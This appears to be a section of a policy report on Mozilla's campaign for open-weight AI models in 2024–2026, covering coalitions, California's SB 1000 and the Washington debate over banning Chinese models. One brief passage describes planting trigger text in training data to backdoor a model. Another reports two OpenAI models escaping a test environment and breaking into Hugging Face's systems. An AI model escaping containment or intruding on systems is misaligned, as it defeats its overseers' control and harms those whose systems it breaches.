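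Mozilla also campaigned against Meta's handling of its other products while staff from the two companies were writing papers together. In spring 2024, weeks after the Columbia Convening, Mozilla organised an open letter asking Meta not to close CrowdTangle before that year's elections. Researchers used the tool to track disinformation on Facebook. Meta closed it in August. In 2025 Mozilla demanded that Meta shut down a public feed in its AI app, where people were posting private conversations with the chatbot, apparently without realising it.

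Meta was Mozilla's ally only on open weights, and an undependable one, because a company that publishes models for commercial reasons can stop when its interests change. Meta moved away from open weights for a time and returned to them only in August 2026.

### A safety agenda for open models

Mozilla and Columbia held a second convening in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, this time on openness and safety. Twelve people spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background paper, and more than 45 attended. François and colleagues published the proceedings, with co-authors from Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Mistral, Google DeepMind and the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies.

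They propose five lines of research:

- involving affected communities in the design of safety systems;
- better content filters, which are programs that check what goes into and comes out of a model;
- tools that developers can use to make open models safe;
- safeguards for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf;
- harms that the usual lists of AI risks leave out, such as military uses.

The most concrete findings concern gaps in existing tools. François and colleagues found no open benchmark for testing whether a model is safe for children. The filters they reviewed for images of child sexual abuse recognise pictures already in a database, so they miss new ones that a model generates. The proceedings at least discuss this risk, which Mozilla had not addressed in 2024. Mozilla and Columbia later launched ROOST, a project that builds open source safety tools.

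The agenda acknowledges that it is an incomplete reply to the frontier labs and MIRI. It concentrates on accidental harm and on deliberate misuse by people with little skill, and leaves highly capable attackers for later work. It defends this choice by arguing that the debate over open models dwells on malicious people and overlooks careless deployment by well-meaning developers. It argues that such carelessness accounts for many of today's most pressing risks, and gives the example of medical transcription software that inserted imaginary treatments into patients' records.

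That is a fair complaint, but a content filter works only if the person running the model wants it there. One of the dozens of tools they list, a training method called Tampering Attack Resistance, directly addresses the labs' objection. It is meant to build safeguards into open weights that later training cannot easily remove. If methods of this kind became reliable, much of the argument over weights would lose its force, but the five research priorities do not single them out.

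### EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the AI Alliance

Of Mozilla's partners, EleutherAI has the idea of openness closest to Mozilla's stated ideal. Its Pythia release included 16 models, 154 checkpoints for each, and tools for reconstructing the exact order in which each model saw its training data. The two organisations also worked together on training data, which most developers of open-weight models keep closed. They led a Dataset Convening that, according to François and colleagues, helped develop tools and best practices for assembling and governing open training datasets.

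This work supports the safety case for openness better than an appeal to open source history does. An attacker can plant text on websites that developers are likely to collect for training, so that a model trained on it misbehaves when its input contains a certain phrase. Outsiders who can trace the training data have some chance of finding the planted text, while published weights alone give them much less evidence.

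Hugging Face has been Mozilla's most regular partner in policy work. It joined Mozilla and EleutherAI in the 2024 letter on SB 1047, took part in the second convening, and signed another letter to California's legislature in 2026. The two organisations also compete a little. Hugging Face hosts datasets as well as models, and Mozilla has started the Mozilla Data Collective, a marketplace where data contributors can set terms and share in the proceeds. In October 2025 Mozilla made the Data Collective the only official source of Common Voice, its large collection of donated voice recordings, which developers were used to downloading from Hugging Face. Mozilla did this to give contributors control. The decision is in some tension with its campaign for fewer restrictions, though people who donate recordings of their own voices have a better claim to set conditions than most developers do.

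Mozilla has kept more distance from IBM and Meta's AI Alliance, which listed Hugging Face but no Mozilla organisation among its founding members and collaborators. Mozilla and the Alliance have often taken the same side, and François and colleagues drew on the Alliance's research into the problems developers face in deploying open models safely. But the Alliance's statements, such as those on SB 1047, are not Mozilla's.

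### The "rebel alliance"

By 2026 Mozilla was putting more of its effort into building things. In *Owners, not renters* (2026), a strategy published that January, it admitted that closed systems were winning because they were "genuinely easier to use". A developer can get a prototype from a closed model in minutes, while the parts of an open system are scattered across dozens of projects that don't fit together well. Mozilla concluded that openness would win only by becoming the better deal, as it believed the open web had done. This differs from its message to legislators, because the obstacle here is inconvenience, which defeating a restrictive bill would not remove.

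Surman (2026) added a political element to the strategy in *Mozilla President*, a June article for *Fortune* whose headline called the movement a "rebel alliance". He hoped that "middle powers" such as Canada and the members of the European Union would join with companies that wanted an alternative to both Silicon Valley and China's labs. He pointed out that the US government's suspension of access to Mythos, a closed model made by Anthropic, had unnerved governments elsewhere. Open weights appeal to countries worried about losing access mainly because nobody can withdraw them, which is also why advocates of restriction object to them.

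In September 2026 Mozilla committed an initial 5 million Canadian dollars to a project with Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. The computing company Hypertec added 1 million, and the Canadian government announced its support. Mozilla said the partners would publish an open standard for connecting the parts of an AI system, so that users could swap one part for another. They would also publish a working version that organisations could install on their own machines. A small manufacturer, for example, could use it to search its manuals and past project files without sending them to an outside company. Mozilla and Mila expected to publish working standards within six months.

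Under a distribution agreement announced the same month, one of Mistral's models became a choice for running Smart Window, an optional Firefox feature that puts an AI assistant beside the web page. *Mozilla and Mistral* (Downes, 2026) quotes Mozilla's chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, warning that "a handful of closed-model companies" could end up controlling the browser, the search engine and the AI model together. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, asked the Smart Window assistant who had written the page he was reading, and it answered incorrectly.

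Mozilla depends on Google's search payments, which complicates its opposition to closed AI labs, and Surman has acknowledged the tension. According to RTTNews' *Mozilla Aims To Bring Openness And User Control To The AI Era*, he argued that both companies share an interest in keeping the web open. He also said at the time that Firefox users would be able to pick ChatGPT, a closed product, for the browser's assistant. Mozilla has also worked with Anthropic, whose researchers used Claude models in early 2026 to find security flaws in Firefox that Mozilla then fixed. None of this has visibly softened Mozilla's position on model weights, but it does mean that Mozilla opposes closed labs only for their market power and lobbying, and is still willing to use or offer their models.

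### Licence revocation in SB 1000

The debate over what counts as open returned to California in June 2026, when a new coalition asked the legislature to amend SB 1000. Its members were Mozilla Corporation, Hugging Face, the code-hosting company GitHub and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs. The state Senate had passed the bill 33 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), and the Assembly was considering it that summer.

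SB 1000 would amend the California AI Transparency Act of 2024, which requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to embed a hidden, machine-readable mark in their output. The act also requires them to revoke the licence of a customer who disables the marking. SB 1000 would rewrite that rule and, according to TechInformed, remove the threshold that limits the act to providers with more than a million monthly users.

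GitHub argued on the coalition's behalf that a duty to revoke open source licences is incompatible with those licences, which are "perpetual and irrevocable" so that people can build on shared code without fear of losing it. The coalition also thought the duty unnecessary, because the law directly covers anyone who modifies and deploys a system. It preferred the European Union's approach, in which the developer of an open model tells users about good practice in the documentation.

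The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software licences, reacted angrily. Bradley Kühn of the Conservancy accused the companies of "misdirection and disinformation", and its template letter to legislators, *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000*, says they appear to be "purposely misunderstanding" open source licensing. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) argues mainly that no widely used generative AI system is open source anyway, that permissive licences such as MIT let a distributor add further terms, and that the GPL, the best-known licence requiring people to share their changes on the same terms, already provides for conflicts with the law.

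The bill's text, which Kühn quotes, supports the coalition on the main point. A provider who licenses a system to anyone must include a term that lets the provider end the licence if the user modifies the system so that it no longer complies. The standard open source licences contain no such term, so they conflict with the bill from the day a system is released. A distributor can add the term to software under the MIT licence, as Kühn argues, but the result would no longer be open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Initiative's draft definition, for example, included the freedom to modify a system "for any purpose, including to change its output".

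His argument about the GPL also helps the other side. Under the clause he cites, someone who cannot satisfy both the licence and another legal obligation may not distribute the software at all. That resolves the conflict in an orderly way, but it would still take the model out of circulation.

Kühn is right that "irrevocable" is too simple, since the GPL ends for anyone who violates it. GitHub's summary also leaves out how narrow the duty to terminate is. The duty applies only when the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has broken the rules, and the provider then has 72 hours to act. The bill explicitly exempts providers from any duty to monitor. A developer whose model is downloaded anonymously would rarely have to terminate a license.

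Whether any affected system is open source depends on which parts of it one counts. The Conservancy finds no "end-to-end" open system among the companies' products. But Black Forest Labs has published the weights of one of its image models under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence, while keeping the training data private. That model does not meet the Initiative's definition of open source AI, yet SB 1000 would conflict with the kind of licence it uses. Removing the user threshold would also extend the rules to small developers who publish under the same licences.

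WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that helps people record and verify video evidence, sided with the Conservancy in August. It argued that once a licensee has removed the marking, ending the licence is the only way to stop that licensee from producing unmarked images indefinitely. This argument would be more persuasive if the bill kept the user threshold. Without the threshold, anyone who modifies a model and offers it to the public in California would probably count as a provider, with a direct duty to mark its output. The problem would remain for licensees who use a modified model privately and publish only the images.

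Open-weight developers may have more to fear from a part of the bill that the coalition's public statement did not mention. The marking must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but anyone who has the weights can often switch it off. The bill requires this only as far as technically feasible, so a court would have to decide whether a developer that had done its best had complied or could not lawfully publish the model.

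## The 2026 debate over banning open-weight models

While Mozilla and its partners were contesting licence terms in California, the Trump administration was considering measures that could have cut American companies off from many of the best open-weight models. Nearly all of these measures targeted Chinese developers rather than open weights as such. But by the summer of 2026 most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so this legal distinction would have mattered less in practice.

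### Kimi K3 and the options in Washington

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that matched the top American models in several areas and cost less to use. American officials had already considered restricting Chinese models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List in 2025, a trade blacklist that would in effect have cut off American users who had no licence. The White House considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who did not want to hold back innovation stopped both plans, but some of them had left the government by the time K3 appeared.

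The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises *New York Times* reporting on the options officials were debating, which included sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. None of these would have stopped an American developer from publishing weights. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* mentions reports of a possible executive order aimed at open models themselves, which might have done so.

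The narrower measures would also have affected users of open models. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to models from many companies. In August, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on it had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A blacklist could not have deleted copies of K3 already downloaded, but few organisations own machines that can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so most would have needed a cloud company to host it.

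Officials also accused Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, said the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable model, which means training its own model on Fable's outputs. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that he called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and condemned only "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The accusation gave the administration a reason to punish a Chinese company without opposing open weights, but it was disputed. Mike Masnick, the editor of the technology blog Techdirt, spoke to several people who did not see how Moonshot could have had time to distill the model, since Fable 5 had been available only briefly.

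### The letter of 24 July

Supporters of open models replied with Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared in his first post on X. Masnick credits Nvidia with organising the letter, while Willison credits Microsoft in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

The signatories begin with economic arguments. A small business or a university can adapt a published model instead of training its own, and save the expensive frontier models for the hardest problems. Published weights create competition among developers and among the companies that host models and build products on them. Customers who hold the weights also cannot be locked in to one supplier. Events in June 2026 supported this last point, when an American export-control order took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for about 20 days and organisations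 that relied on them could do nothing about it (Shrivastava, 2026, *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*).

On safety, the signatories concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The 2023 statement had left this out. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that outsiders cannot see how closed models fail, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The June shutdown is a good example. However, the same concentration helps against misuse, because a company can stop a dangerous use everywhere at once.

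The signatories also defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique. They want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with unlawful copying from closed models, not broad limits on distillation. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms. Mozilla's coalition made a similar request in 2024, when it asked the Commerce Department to look for evidence of marginal risk before imposing any restrictions.

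### Mozilla's new company

Twenty-five organisations signed the letter at launch, including Mozilla, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face and Mistral. Microsoft (2026), which posted its own copy, counted more than 270 by 3 August, including EleutherAI, OpenAI and Google.

This coalition differed from the one in 2023. The earlier statement was signed by individuals, many of them from groups that campaign on civil rights or corporate power. The 2026 signatories are organisations, mostly businesses. Staff from the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, Access Now, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology signed in 2023, but none of these organisations is on the final 2026 list.

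The 2023 signatories wrote about public scrutiny and accountability, whereas the new letter promises American leadership and points out that the US military runs on open source software. That suited an administration preoccupied with China, but it was an odd position for Mozilla, whose president had called a month earlier for an alternative to both Silicon Valley and China's labs. It is also a risky argument for openness, because an official who cares mainly about America's lead could conclude that American companies should keep their best weights away from rivals.

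Many signatories stood to gain. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run models themselves, and Microsoft and Dell sell computing power. Meta and Mistral publish models. Perplexity, Replit and ServiceNow build products on models and benefit when models get cheaper, as do the start-ups in which Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest. Nvidia also had an interest in steering the discussion towards openness because the main alternative was tighter chip export controls.

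OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, signed the letter only over the following weekend, after their absence had become news. On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters that "having more models is a good thing" without directly opposing a ban, according to Fortune (2026). Yet the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. OpenAI could push for those restrictions and still sign because the letter does not mention China.

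*Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026), by Mozilla's chief technology officer, explains why Mozilla signed the letter. He wrote that Mozilla was "a very different company from many of the signatories" but believed in the letter's substance, particularly openness as a route to safety. Mozilla also joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group for sharing open security tools. *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance* (Kelley, 2026) reported on the group's launch on 27 July.

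### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, as Axios notes in *Anthropic's lonely island*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his reasons on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression. Whether anyone publishes the weights is irrelevant to this fear, since the most dangerous model might be one that a lab trains in secret for the Chinese army. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he considers open weights riskier in this respect because their developers can hardly monitor or withdraw them. But he thinks banning American businesses from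 using Chinese models would protect nobody, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Instead, he wants the government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese labs build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He also wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He admits the tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

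He accepts most of the letter's economic argument and its wording on distillation, but rejects the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argues, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. The signatories have no answer to this, since their examples of defence come from cybersecurity, where a company can fix a flaw and send the fix to every user.

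Amodei does not specify what should happen to a model that fails the tests. If the government could block it, the tests might keep only open models off the market, as under Anthropic's 2024 proposal. Amodei says testing should settle that question, and cites early research on training methods that might make open weights safer. His policy could therefore have the effect of a ban on the most capable open models, although it is not itself a ban.

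Anthropic sells only closed models and was preparing to go public, so it would profit from almost any limit on open ones. One anonymous source told Axios that leading labs or their allies had approached the administration every few months with an idea for banning open-source models. If Anthropic was one of those labs, this is hard to reconcile with Amodei's denial. The *New York Times* report fits the denial better, because sanctions for distillation would restrict Chinese rivals without banning open weights.

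In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) is not persuaded by the company's stated position. He writes in the rest of the headline that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". He argues that distillation, in which a developer compares its model's answers with those of a stronger model and adjusts its own model, is a form of learning and not theft. He points out that the frontier labs trained their own models on other people's writing and that Anthropic paid a large settlement over pirated books. He also predicts that restrictions would leave the next generation of software built on foreign models.

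The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it does not settle whether a government should let a rival state's companies use fraudulent accounts to copy a model's abilities. Masnick's argument about consequences is stronger. Chips and distillation both help Chinese labs produce strong models, and those labs publish most of the best open weights. If Amodei's first two measures worked, developers everywhere would have weaker open models, unless American or European companies released better ones.

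### The retreat in August

The administration backed away from the harshest options in August and turned to making American models more competitive. Its new AI framework lets companies submit closed models for government review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

Mozilla's statement in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it" is accurate for open weights in general but too strong for Chinese models. Axios called the administration's policy on those "far from resolved", and the administration could still use the blacklist and sanctions. The letter was only part of the reason for the retreat. Industry officials did not expect hard measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit in September, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought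 the administration feared "a closed AI oligopoly" more than it feared Chinese competition.

The framework also became less voluntary than it first appeared. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described the framework, which the government had still not published, as a de facto licensing system.

### How close open models have come

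Mozilla published its first *State of Open Source AI* report in July and a revised edition in September. In the revised edition, the best open model trailed the leading closed one by three points on an index of general ability, at 60% of the price. Closed models kept a large lead on some tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% on a test of finding several facts in a very long text, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%.

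Mozilla also estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. For closed models, that length doubles roughly every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. For open models, it doubles every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in under a year if both trends continued. But Mozilla's July edition shows that open models have nearly caught up on benchmarks before. The average gap fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025, then widened to 3.3 as closed models improved at reasoning.

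Near-parity strengthens the economic case for openness, because a ban would now deprive businesses of something almost as good as the closed models and much cheaper. It also strengthens the safety worry, because if a closed model becomes able to give serious help with a weapon, an open model that anyone could run without safeguards may be able to do so a few months later. In 2024, when the Commerce Department decided to watch for such abilities instead of restricting weights, estimates of the lag between closed and open models ranged from a year and a half to two years. A government now has perhaps a quarter of that time to respond. The lag for hacking is somewhat longer, at six to seven months in October 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

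The gap between open models' use and their revenue is real, but smaller than Mozilla's Krikorian suggests. He wrote that open models do "about a third of the world's AI work" but collect about 4% of the money. Both numbers describe OpenRouter, which does not carry the traffic that goes directly to ChatGPT or Claude. They also come from different periods. In mid-2025, when open models earned 4% of revenue, they handled about a fifth of the activity, not a third.

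The survey behind the report is more reliable. SlashData, a research company, ran it with Mozilla in May 2026 among 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of open-model users had them in production, meaning in a finished product or service, compared with 63% of closed-model users. Among professional developers, production use of closed models rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while production use of open models rose only from 53% to 57%.

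Mozilla and SlashData attribute the 12-point deficit to poor tools for hosting and maintaining open models. This is plausible, because developers rarely complained about the models' performance and large companies' budgets did not seem to help. Some developers may also pick open models for experiments they never meant to put into production. Either way, the deficit is little reassurance about misuse, because an attacker may need a model to work only once, rather than reliably for years as a business does.

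### Attackers and defenders

Shortly before the letter appeared, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Hugging Face then used a Chinese AI model to work out what had happened. The incident supports two of the letter's claims, because a closed lab lost control of its models and a defender found a use for a model from outside the American labs. It does not show that Hugging Face needed open weights, or that access to them helps defenders more than attackers overall.

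Tests in the following months gave evidence for both sides. In July, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies jointly found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. This result was awkward for Mozilla because it publishes Firefox's code so that anyone can inspect and improve it, and a capable model helps attackers exploit that openness faster. Mozilla can respond by delivering fixes sooner, but attackers benefit before it does.

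Krikorian replied to Amodei that a lab can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears "were never customers". The second claim is wrong in general, since OpenAI found state-backed hackers among its users in 2024 and closed their accounts. Krikorian is right that revocation has limits, because attackers who lose an account can turn to an open model.

Krikorian made a better case against a ban in Artifacts' interview *Open it up*. He said a ban would not stop bad actors and would leave much of the internet unfamiliar with the models until a breach occurred. He wanted developers to build open safeguards and detection tools instead. Amodei also thinks a ban on business use would not affect attackers, so he and Mozilla agree on this narrow question.

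The letter's claim about defenders is reasonable but unproven in cybersecurity. Open models can help both attackers and defenders, and the outcome depends heavily on how quickly defenders fix their systems. The claim has much less support in biology, where vulnerabilities can't be fixed with a software update.

### Mandatory testing and the bills in Congress

Neither Krikorian's article nor his interview addresses mandatory testing, the part of Amodei's proposal that matters most for open weights. Mozilla supports regulation in general. In 2025 it told the White House that "well-designed regulation is needed" and called for strong federal legislation, according to MLex's *Mozilla calls for strong federal AI rules, open-source investment* (2025). In its *Open Letter to the White House*, the Mozilla Foundation demanded testing of the AI systems that federal agencies use. That demand concerns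 the government's use of AI, not whether a developer may publish a model. Mozilla seems to have taken no public position on mandatory testing before release.

Congress has since made the question more pressing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

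The MONITOR Act's approval requirement closely resembles the licensing that Mozilla opposed in 2023. Mozilla seems not to have commented on any of the three bills, though two of them were only days old in early December. Other supporters of open models had already appealed to Congress. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

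The effect on developers who publish weights will depend heavily on whether the regulator tests only the version they submit or also versions that a hostile user could create by fine-tuning it. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed that testing cover such fine-tuning.
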